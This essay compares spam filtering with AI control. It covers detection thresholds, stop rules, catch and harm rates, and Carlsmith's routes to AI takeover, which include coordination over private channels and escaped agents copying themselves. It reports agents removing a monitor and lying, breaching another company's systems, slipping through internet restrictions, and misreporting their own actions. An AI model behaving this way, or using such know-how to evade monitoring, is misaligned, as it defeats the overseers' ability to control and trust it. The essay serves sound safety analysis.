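# Catching the first attempt in AI control and tolerating gaming in spam defense

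## Two kinds of defense against repeated attacks

Spam defense tries to keep unsolicited bulk messages out of mailboxes and manipulative pages out of search results. AI control, a much younger field within AI safety research, looks for ways to get useful work from an AI model that may be working against the people who run it. Attackers in both fields can try repeatedly, but defenders in the two fields have come to treat a successful attack very differently.

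Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail's filter blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that impersonate somebody to steal passwords or money) and malware. Up to one in a thousand of these messages still reaches an inbox. A user who finds one, such as a fake parcel notice, marks it as spam and moves on, and Google keeps the service running. A few more will get through the next day, and some will be of a kind new to the filter. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

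OpenAI uses its own AI models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how another model reads the record of each session, looks for behavior that fits neither the user's intent nor the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. If a reviewer finds that an agent was trying to do something forbidden, marking the case and moving on would make little sense, because the same model is running in a great many other sessions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to one long-running model after seeing unwanted behavior, and restored limited access only after building new tests and safeguards.

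### Attempts, catches, false alarms and audits

An *attempt* is one action by which the attacker tries to get what the defender wants to prevent, such as sending a fraudulent email or making an unauthorized change to a program. A *catch* is detecting an attempt in time to prevent its harm. The *catch rate*, c, is the chance that the defender catches any one attempt, and the *harm rate*, h, is the chance that an attempt goes undetected and does its harm. The two rates can add up to less than one because some attempts fail unnoticed, like a phishing email sent to a mailbox that nobody opens. If c = 0.90 and h = 0.04, the remaining 6% of attempts fail without the defender noticing them.

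US agencies have an official term close to "attempt", which is "control incident". According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, guidance that three agencies issued in October 2026 defines it as significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise the limits or oversight measures their operator has set. The definition applies whatever the agents' reasons for acting. It is narrower than "attempt", which also covers attempts that somebody stops before they compromise anything.

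A *false alarm* is a harmless message or action that the defender flags as an attack. Spam researchers saw early that reducing one of a filter's two types of error tends to increase the other. Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen (2004), in *Spam Filter Analysis*, measured the share of spam that a filter lets through (the false acceptance rate, FAR) and the share of legitimate mail that it rejects (the false rejection rate, FRR). Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, by blocking all mail or none. They argued that losing a legitimate message is much worse than receiving spam, so they squared the term for lost mail in their formula for a filter's "wrongness": (FRR + 0.01)² × (FAR + 0.01). On this scale, a filter that passes 1% of spam and rejects 5% of legitimate mail is three times as bad as one with the two figures swapped. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now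 Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, relayed Google's claim that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder, well below the 1% and 5% rejection rates in that comparison.

An *audit* is a closer examination of a selected message or action, by people or another model, that takes more resources. The *audit budget* is the money, staff time or computing power the defender has for audits. Audits separate catches from false alarms. The newer monitor that OpenAI built after its pause can halt a session and alert the user, who reviews what the agent was doing and lets it continue if the alarm was false.

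### When a defender can afford to lose

Mail filtering is the standard example of a *tolerated-loss defense*. The defender expects attacks to continue, accepts that some fraction will succeed, and keeps correcting the defense. Much of the correction comes from successful attacks that users report. Google trained a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) on phishing, malware and spam. The model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed a thousand times as much user-reported spam each day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

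The clearest account of when this defense makes sense comes from AI research. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much by itself and only average behavior does, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In the formal version, the goal is to keep the total loss, measured against a system that always acts as its users would want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Here ρ is the most loss any single decision can cause, k is the delay (counted in decisions) before the system can learn from a mistake, and T is the total number of decisions.

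Total losses keep growing, but the bound on the average loss per decision falls as 1/√T, so running the system a hundred times as long cuts that bound to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a bound only for a well-behaved class of learning problems. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

Spam fits these terms well. T is enormous, k is the lag between a new trick and an updated filter, and ρ is small because a phishing email can ruin its victim but not the mail system or the other users. This approach fails if ρ is very large, because one bad decision within the lag may then do more damage than all the later learning can prevent. It also fails if the attacker can tamper with the correcting process. Spammers can't switch off a filter, even when they fool it. Christiano requires that AI systems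 likewise be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources.

### Catching the model first

Some harm is *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo it or compensate for it. A defender facing such harm needs a *stop-on-catch defense*, which aims to catch the attacker before any unacceptable success and then ends the attacker's access.

AI control is a defense of this sort against an *untrusted model*, an AI model that, for all its operators know, may be working against them. The term leaves open the model's motives, which are in dispute. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they extend the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity", but they doubt that misleading output from a language model shows intent to deceive. Control researchers plan for the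 bad case either way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much of the early work in the field, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that control means assuming the AIs are very badly misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and looking for ways to use them anyway.

AI control aims to catch the model before it causes a catastrophe. A catch counts as a success because it changes what the developer will do. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* accepts two outcomes. Either somebody catches the model before it causes a catastrophe, or nobody ever catches it and no catastrophe happens.

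Catching a model once matters a great deal. Redwood Research argues that a developer with clear evidence of an attempt might well stop using the model, and that even a developer who kept using it could study the failed attempt and make the next one harder. Getting caught even a few times would sharply cut the model's chances of ever succeeding. This is the reverse of a common worry about advanced AI, that safety measures need to fail only once, at a bad moment.

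"Catch" therefore has to mean more in AI control than it does in spam filtering. Redwood Research reserves the word for actions that are strong direct evidence of scheming, meaning that a model is deliberately subverting the safety measures around it. If a monitor blocks an odd-looking action and everyone attributes it to a bug, the harm is prevented, but the developer has learned nothing that would make it stop using the model.

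A *stop rule* is a developer's commitment about what it will halt after a catch, who will do it, how fast and until when. Redwood Research wants developers to commit in advance, because customers and others will press to keep the model running and speed may be crucial. A developer might not stop, however. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly keep using a scheming model.

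One objection to the plan is that a developer that would shut down a scheming model perhaps should not have deployed it at all. *Catching AIs red-handed* answers "maybe" and gives the example of a developer that first puts the chance of scheming at 25%, then lowers its estimate to 10% on further evidence. At 10%, it could be reasonable to invest in catching the model in time without also investing up front in ways to use a known schemer safely.

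### Why spam comes up in arguments about AI

Computers can't directly measure whether a reader wants a message or whether a web page answers a question, so engineers measure a stand-in, which attackers then manipulate. A naive Bayesian filter, one of the types that Garcia and colleagues tested, learns from sorted mail how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the strongest indicators in a new message into a probability. Spammers responded by padding their messages with random dictionary words or paragraphs from the news. Similarly, early search engines ranked a page by how well its words matched the query, and site owners stuffed their pages with keywords until a good match was weak evidence of relevance. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) treats this history as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people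 use it for control. The paper adds that any other technical stand-in for relevance remains exposed to the same pressure.

AI developers also rely on proxy measures, such as the ratings people give a model's answers. Pessimists fear that a capable enough model will find bad answers that get high ratings. Spam is the natural counterexample, because spammers have attacked the proxy measures used in mail and search for decades, and people still use both every day.

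Spam defenses have held up because engineers kept changing them. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) traces Google's revisions from Panda, its first major publicly announced update, in 2011, through the machine-learning component RankBrain in 2015 to the language model BERT, which Google released in 2018 and later built into search. In March 2026, Google began a spam update that was the year's first confirmed spam enforcement action, according to PPC Land's *Google's March 2026 spam update is live* (2026). Google lists another in June, and its *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records one that took three days to roll out. *User First Intelligence* (2026) mentions another in September, bringing the year's total to at least four.

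A measure that is permanently open to gaming can still be worth using if somebody keeps correcting it, so a flawed measure need not end in disaster. This argument depends on the conditions in Christiano's definition, however, and spam did defeat one search engine. Willison (2007) remarked that spam created the market opportunity for Google when AltaVista succumbed to it in 1997–98. He meant this as the bright side of spam, and users did benefit by moving to a better search engine. But the correction came from a competitor after the original defender had lost, and a second defender can't be counted on after an irreversible harm.

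Correction also requires people to recognize a loss, as recipients of junk email usually do. Christiano warns that even if every AI decision is low-stakes, the world could still go badly wrong in many small ways that humans cannot understand.

The same disagreement appears in current debate about AI, mostly without reference to spam. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, calls alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, "a process, not an endpoint", and observes that the risks of new technologies usually become apparent quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a developer that patches one marginal issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Hanania's view is stronger where failures are early, small and visible. If the failure that matters is large and no smaller one precedes it, a record of successful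 patches gives little reassurance.

### Strangers and copies

Computer security has a similar distinction. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris writes that companies protect themselves from their users mostly with fixed, automatic limits, because users are numerous and need little access. Employees need broad access, so companies have them check each other's work. Employees are also few, and a company can fire those it catches breaking the rules or have them arrested, so they get little practice against its defenses. Shlegeris thinks an AI workforce combines the hard parts of both problems, because it has the access of employees and the numbers of outsiders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pictured perhaps 100,000 AIs running in parallel, each about 15 times as fast as a human.

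| | Tolerated-loss defense: spam filtering | Stop-on-catch defense: AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Many strangers, most of them unconnected | Many copies of one model, with broad access |
| Number of attempts | Millions a minute, without end | Unknown, possibly very few before the first catch |
| Cost of one success | Usually a moment's annoyance, sometimes one victim's money | Possibly irreversible harm on a large scale |
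| Meaning of a catch | One message fewer, and an example for the filter | Evidence about every copy, and the trigger for the stop rule |

The last row has a drawback, which a commenter on Shlegeris's essay illustrated by comparing a team of 100 programmers with a "team" of 100 agents that all run on the same model. Firing one careless programmer removes about 1% of the company's developers, but any response to one misbehaving agent has to affect all 100. The defender therefore learns far more from a catch than from a blocked email, but acting on it is also far more disruptive, so the developer has a reason to hesitate just when the plan calls for a halt.

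With either defense, defenders must decide how many successful attacks they can accept, which for some harms is none. That limit determines how likely they must be to detect each attempt, which in turn determines how much they must spend on audits. They must also decide, preferably beforehand, what to do after catching an attempt. Finally, they need a way to estimate how many attempts they missed, since those don't appear in their records.

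## Deciding how many successful attacks to accept

A stricter spam filter also blocks more legitimate mail, so an email provider tightens its filter only until the harm from losing more legitimate mail would outweigh the benefit of blocking more spam. The provider tolerates the spam that still gets through.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million spam messages and a million good ones each day. Each spam message that reaches an inbox wastes one cent's worth of the reader's time, and each good message lost costs a dollar. The provider can choose among three filter settings.

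| Setting | Spam let through | Cost of that spam | Good mail lost | Cost of that mail | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50,000 | $500 | 100 | $100 | $600 |
| Medium | 10,000 | $100 | 200 | $200 | $300 |
| Strict | 5,000 | $50 | 500 | $500 | $550 |

Moving from loose to medium prevents $400 in harm from spam and loses another $100 in good mail, so it is worth doing. Moving from medium to strict prevents only another $50 in harm and loses another $300 in good mail. The provider therefore stays at medium and accepts the 10,000 successful attempts a day that result, without picking that number beforehand. If each spam message cost its reader ten cents, strict would be the cheapest setting, and the provider would accept 5,000 successful attempts a day.

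In symbols, the provider minimizes a·S·FAR + b·L·FRR + R. S and L are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, FAR and FRR are the shares of spam let through and of legitimate mail rejected, a and b are the costs of one error of each type, and R is the cost of running the filter. Tightening the filter pays as long as the first term falls by more than the other two rise. (The costs a and b also determine how sure the filter must be before it blocks any one message.)

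The formula works because the harm a spam message does hardly depends on how many others get through. The ten-thousandth fake parcel notice of the day wastes about as much time as the first, so the provider can multiply the average harm per message by the number that get through. The formula also covers messages that empty someone's bank account, as long as such losses are common enough to average and none threatens the mail service itself.

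### What spam earns and what it costs

Filters can hurt spammers without stopping every message, but spammers can stay in business with almost no successes. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how rare those successes were by taking over part of Storm, a working spam botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). Storm's master servers sent orders through go-between machines to the infected computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these go-betweens and rewrote the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copied pharmacy site took no payment details, so the researchers counted each visit to its purchase page as an attempted purchase.

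Over 26 days, Storm addressed 347,590,389 pharmacy advertisements through these machines. The advertisements brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages. All but one of the attempted purchases were for "male-enhancement" products.

Those 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or a little under $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire advertised prices from $70 to over $100 per million, so a merchant who paid the going rate would have lost most of the money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves. They already controlled the infected computers, so an extra message cost them almost nothing. Their main expense was labor, which the researchers guessed meant two or three good programmers. Because the researchers had handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, they estimated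 its total pharmacy revenue at about $7,000 a day. A company that advertises by post pays at least 25 cents per letter and would be ruined even at a response rate thousands of times higher than Storm's.

An attacker with costs this low doesn't give up when a filter blocks 99% of the messages. Spammers responded to better filters partly by sending more. Blacklisting didn't stop them either, since 81% of the infected machines that reported deliveries appeared on a widely used blacklist. Still, the pharmacy campaign's profit margin looked thin enough that new defenses might have eliminated it. The researchers warned others not to apply their rates elsewhere because they had studied only one botnet.

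Storm also sent fake greeting cards that tried to infect the reader's computer. The researchers swapped in a harmless program, and 541 computers ran it, roughly one for every 226,000 of the about 122 million messages. That success rate was some 55 times that of the pharmacy advertisements. Each real infection would have given Storm another machine to send spam with, so the losses could compound. A provider therefore has good reason to treat a missed malware message as more harmful than a missed advertisement, and to filter malware more strictly.

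Spam costs society far more than it earns for spammers and the merchants they advertise. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that American firms and consumers lost almost $20 billion a year to spam, while spammers and those merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. The working-paper version, by Reiley and Rao (2012), put this ratio of about 100 to 1 at three times the ratio for car theft. The costs include time spent deleting spam, good messages lost in junk folders, and server hardware. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the economists' estimate that mail systems needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam.

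Even this cost is small per message. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts the volume at the time at about 100 billion spam messages a day. Dividing the American cost by that worldwide volume gives about a twentieth of a cent per message. The cost per message sent to Americans was higher, because they received only part of the spam, but it was below a cent if they received more than about 6% of it.

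Part of the $20 billion bill is the cost of defense, including the good mail that filters lose. Stricter filters would raise that cost, so the size of the bill doesn't by itself show that providers tolerate too much spam. The ratio of 100 to 1 is a better argument for putting spammers out of business than for tightening filters.

Kaspersky (2026), a security company that uses data from its own products, classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam. It also counted more than 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15% more than the year before. Gmail reports blocking nearly 10 million messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day.

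### Two losses with the same average

Suppose a million people each lose one cent, for a total of $10,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion. The expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is also $10,000. A defender has good reasons to pay more to prevent the second, although one who considered only expected loss would pay the same to prevent either.

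One reason a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion can be worse than a certain loss of $10,000 is that the defender may be unable to bear the larger loss. A large company can absorb a loss of $10,000, but losing $10 billion would bankrupt most companies. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to its owner. On that assumption, a defender with $11 billion would pay up to about $26,000 to remove the risk, more than two and a half times its expected cost of $10,000.

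The small losses also give the defender a chance to learn. After a thousand people have lost a cent each, the damage is only $10, and the defender can look for the cause. The $10 billion loss happens all at once, perhaps with no smaller loss beforehand to learn from.

The probability of a disaster is also hard to estimate. A provider can measure the cost of spam from millions of examples, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the danger and the true probability is one in a thousand, but otherwise trusts its estimate. The expected loss is then about $110,000, eleven times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even a defender who cares only about expected cost therefore has reason to take that possibility into account.

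Finally, the defender may not bear the full loss from an attack. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from the $10 billion disaster is $1,000, and other people bear the rest. If it counts only its own losses, it will choose too little protection. Spammers are an extreme case of imposing costs on others, at about $100 for every dollar they take in.

### A cap on irreversible harm

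For irreversible harm, a defender can set a limit on the chance that the harm happens even once while the system is in use. If an untrusted model makes N independent attempts, each with probability h of causing the harm, that chance is 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ. If h is one in a thousand, which would be an excellent result for a spam filter, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over the same number of attempts, the defender would need an h of about one in 100,000.

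Attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, since whatever fools a monitor once may fool it again. But the chance of at least one success is never more than N × h, however the attempts are related, so a defender who keeps N × h under the cap has met the cap. The defender can lower h by catching more attempts, or lower N by ending the model's access after a catch.

The cap has to cover the whole period of use. A 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to 18% over 20 years. Similarly, a developer that judges each new model separately could keep each one under its cap and still accumulate a large total risk.

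A cap is cruder than the spam calculation. A risk just below the cap is acceptable and one just above it is not, whatever the benefits of running the system, and a cap of zero would rule out nearly every system. A cap makes sense mainly when the harm is too large to absorb and the defender couldn't learn from it in time, which is also when a cost-benefit calculation is least reliable.

### What OpenAI treats as unacceptable

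AI developers have to decide which harms need such a limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capabilities behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with earlier tools. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people feel it immediately or no feasible measure can remedy it.

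Harm is "irremediable" if it can't be reversed, and "instantaneous" if it arrives too fast to prevent, whether or not it can be repaired later. Either property undermines a defense that tolerates some losses, because such a defense needs time to learn from each loss and a way to recover from it.

OpenAI does leave some harms to that sort of defense. In 2025, it dropped persuasion from the framework because persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, suggests that monitoring after release may suit harmful manipulation better than testing before it. An influence campaign usually takes time to work, so there is a chance to detect and stop it.

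OpenAI was revising the 2025 framework in 2026. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model, Astra, seemed to be reaching the framework's highest level of cybersecurity capability, "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that most of the document dated to 2023. OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime, and in September its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model designated Critical.

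Neither OpenAI framework sets a maximum probability of disaster where it describes how the company accepts risk. Instead, OpenAI promises in one document to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and in the other to keep it within "acceptable levels". Both frameworks do put numbers on the size of the harm. The threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which is much lower than the threshold in the 2025 document. The company also estimates probabilities for several kinds of harm, but it leaves its leaders and advisers to judge what is acceptable.

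An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". More recent statements have added procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and access.

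OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed a different kind of numerical limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This would limit what models can do until developers show more evidence, but it wouldn't set how much risk may remain afterwards.

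Any published probability would rest on guesses about N and h, and stating a cap would force the developer to write those guesses down. The developer could adjust them until they gave the answer it wanted, which is a reasonable argument against publishing a probability. But people outside the company could dispute written guesses more easily than a word like "sufficiently".

### The first critical try

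People who worry about AI takeover often argue that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", because nobody will be around to learn from a failure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define this claim precisely, and he finds that several versions of it are true but not very alarming.

On his account, an action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption that, if false, would lead to a critical failure. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because it relies on the assumption that nobody has poisoned it. You wouldn't learn from being wrong, but you are very unlikely to be wrong. Likewise, anybody who wants a certain failure never to happen must avoid it the first time and every later time. This follows from the word "never" and is not evidence of how difficult the task is.

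Carlsmith also points out that developers can still learn from lesser failures. They might, for example, catch AIs attempting a takeover. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practicing in similar situations with lower stakes. In his view, the real worry about AI is that such practice won't be similar enough to the real situation, perhaps because the AIs are working to defeat attempts to learn what they want.

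He locates the critical try using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Once AIs have this advantage, safety can no longer rest on what they are unable to do and depends instead on what they choose to do. People might not notice when this happens, and there may be no sharp moment, only a series of systems with increasingly good odds of success.

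Carlsmith describes four routes to takeover. In the first, a single AI agent can take over alone. He thinks people should try to keep any agent from ever reaching this position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. In the second, no agent can take over alone, but a group can by coordinating. This is harder to rule out, because the best protection against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs, which might join it. Developers could reduce the danger by denying AIs private channels for making plans.

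The other two routes involve no coordination. Many agents might seek power within a short time, each for its own reasons. A war or natural disaster could trigger this by improving all their chances at once, and so could one agent's visible attempt. Cutting off communication between them wouldn't help.

In the slow version, one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto computers in one country. Months later, another does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. No single escape is a catastrophe, but humans could end up disempowered if there are enough escapes and people can't find and remove the copies. The agents could even be fighting each other throughout. The longer period makes it easier for AIs to add to the damage without coordinating, but it also gives people more time to repair it.

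Neither way of setting a limit quite fits this slow route. Each escape looks like the sort of loss that a spam defense would tolerate, since people can still recover from it. But once the total passes the point of no return, the harm is no longer just the sum of the individual losses. A defender therefore needs to limit how many escaped agents are active at any time. In a steady state, that number equals the rate of escapes multiplied by the average time it takes to deal with one. Ten escapes a month that each take six months to clean up leave 60 agents at large, and cutting the cleanup to one month leaves ten. Halving the cleanup time reduces the number as much as halving the rate of escapes, but only while people can still correct anything.

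### Will there be many tries?

The common reply to the first-critical-try argument is that developers will get many attempts, because the first general AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity. Current systems are already fairly general and have improved step by step, so people can gather evidence about alignment from each one before building the next. On this view, the system that disempowers humanity would be the last try rather than the first. Critics who make this reply accept that AI would be hard to withdraw once it is widely used, but they point out that the same is true of electricity and the internet.

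Events in 2026 support part of this. The Hugging Face breach was a serious failure but fell far short of a catastrophe. Before it, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It also isolated these models more strictly from the internet and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

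Some failures were discovered before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and more likely to act without permission, than its predecessor. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

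The same report also gives reason to doubt that the lessons last. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI had been strengthening those restrictions since the Hugging Face breach. The second failure did much less damage, so the company may well have improved, but it had not yet eliminated the kind of failure it was trying to prevent.

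Even many early attacks help defenders only if they resemble the one that matters. Spammers have no reason to wait, so they give defenders a steady supply of realistic examples. An AI that wanted power might have good reason to wait, since an attempt made while it was weak would probably fail and would warn its developers. Its good behavior until then would be poor evidence of what it would do later. Evidence could also become harder to collect, as InfoCom reports that OpenAI found monitoring gets more difficult as models become more capable.

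Calling the decisive system a last try doesn't remove the problem, because nobody can learn from a last try either. Electricity is also an imperfect comparison. People couldn't easily give it up, but each electrical accident does limited damage, and engineers have used past accidents to prevent new ones. Carlsmith asks whether this will continue to be true of AI.

The many-tries reply is most convincing for the slow route to takeover, where each escape counts as a try and people have months to respond. It also works against the claim that the first general AI will decide everything, though that claim doesn't appear in Carlsmith's analysis. It is least convincing for a single model that becomes able to take over alone, because earlier tries would make that model safer only if it, or models much like it, had already shown how they behave when they have a real chance of success.

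## Setting the detection probability

Once a defender knows how much harm it can accept, it has to decide how strong the evidence of an attack must be before it acts. A spam filter gives only a probability that a message is spam, and a monitor watching an AI model gives only a degree of suspicion.

### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose there is a probability p that a message is an attack. If M is the cost of missing an attack, letting the message through has an expected cost of p × M. If F is the cost of a false alarm, blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

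p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the defender should block any message that is more likely than not to be an attack. In the earlier example of an email provider, blocking a good message costs a dollar and letting a spam message through costs a cent, so the provider should block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above 100/101, or about 99%.

The classic setting for spam is stricter. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) count losing one good message as being as bad as missing λ spam messages, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). For a filter that deletes what it blocks, they follow a 1998 study by Sahami and colleagues and set λ to 999, so the filter deletes a message only if the probability of spam is above 0.999. They thought this reasonable because most users would find losing a legitimate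 message unacceptable.

A gentler response justifies a lower threshold. The filter could return a suspicious message to its sender and ask them to resend it to a private address with the answer to a riddle, such as "What is the capital of France?" A mistake then gives the sender only a little extra work, so the researchers set λ to 9, for a threshold of 0.9. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion paper by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, adds a filter that only marks messages and leaves them in the mailbox. The two errors are then about equally bad, so λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

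These values of λ are judgments about what users would mind, and other researchers have made very different ones. When the two error rates are equal, the "wrongness" formula of Garcia and colleagues weights a small rise in the share of good mail lost only twice as heavily as the same rise in the share of spam let through.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a naive Bayesian filter on 481 spam messages that one of them had received and 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists. They trained the filter on nine-tenths of the messages, tested it on the rest, and rotated until they had tested it on every message. They counted each blocked legitimate message as λ errors and each missed spam message as one. With λ at 1, the best version caught 83% of the spam and had less than a fifth as many errors as having no filter. With λ at 9, it caught 78% and had about a quarter as many.

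With λ at 999, two of the four versions had more than four times the weighted error of using no filter. They caught about 74% of the spam, and their published precision implies that they blocked only about two of the 2,412 good messages. But those two counted as much as 1,998 missed spam messages, and there were only 481 spam messages in total. The other two versions, which reduced each word to its dictionary form, beat having no filter only when they used exactly 300 words as evidence, where they lost no good mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted messages, but worked well with a safety net.

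The rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. A naive Bayesian filter can be overconfident because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words such as "credit" and "card" tend to appear together. If only 99% of the messages that score 0.999 are really spam, with λ at 999, deleting them does about ten times as much harm as letting them through.

### Reversing the costs

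When an AI action could do irreversible harm, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.001. The threshold falls much further if the harm is catastrophic and the response is cheap. Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion, the damage threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and any of three responses would prevent that loss. The response costs here are only illustrative.

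| Response to a suspicious action | Cost if the action was harmless | Respond if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Have somebody review the action | $100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Halt the session for a day | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Stop using the model everywhere | $10 million | About 1 in 100 |

A developer therefore needs several thresholds. Very weak evidence can justify a review. A full stop requires much stronger evidence, but still far less than a spam filter needs before deleting an advertisement.

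The calculation becomes less useful when M is very large. As M grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero and the defender has to stop every action, which amounts to not using the model. Chances as small as one in ten million are also hard to estimate. In practice, a defender can rank actions by how suspicious they look and review as many as it can, starting from the top.

### What a stop rule changes

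The threshold applies to one action at a time. The risk over a whole period of use also depends on what the defender does after catching an attempt.

Suppose an untrusted model makes one attempt after another, with catch rate c and harm rate h, and the first catch ends everything. Let P be the chance that the harm happens before a catch. The first attempt does the harm with probability h. With probability 1 − c − h it neither does harm nor leads to a catch, and the model is back where it started, with the same chance P of succeeding later. So

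P = h + (1 − c − h) × P,

which gives

P = h / (h + c).

If c = 0.999 and h = 0.001, P is 0.1%. With the weaker detector from the first section, where c = 0.90 and h = 0.04, P is about 4.3%.

Now suppose the defender has the same detector but lets the model continue after each catch, as a mail provider in effect does with spammers. The chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ, which keeps growing with the number of attempts.

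| Attempts the model would make if nobody stopped it | Chance of harm if the first catch ends everything | Chance of harm if attempts continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, so the difference between them comes entirely from the stop rule. A spam filter doesn't need a stop rule because only one spam message in 1,000 attempts is expected to reach an inbox.

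A stop rule also lets the detector miss about a thousand times as often for the same risk. Without the rule, staying under the earlier cap of 1% over 1,000 attempts requires an h of about one in 100,000. With it, a catch only has to be 99 times as likely as the harm, so c = 0.99 and h = 0.01 are enough.

Attempts that end in neither harm nor a catch drop out of the formula, so only the ratio of h to c matters. Suppose safeguards block nearly every attempt, but reviewers recognize only half of them as attacks and mistake the rest for bugs. With c = 0.5 and h = 0.001, the chance of harm is still only 0.2%. The model gets more tries when attempts go unrecognized, but it also risks getting caught each time.

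A monitor that misses many suspicious steps can still have a very high catch rate if the harm takes several steps. If the model has to complete ten suspicious steps, and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one in time, the model gets through all ten with probability 1/1,024, so h is about 0.001 and c is about 0.999. If the harm took only one step, the same monitor would catch it 50% of the time.

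### What the formula assumes

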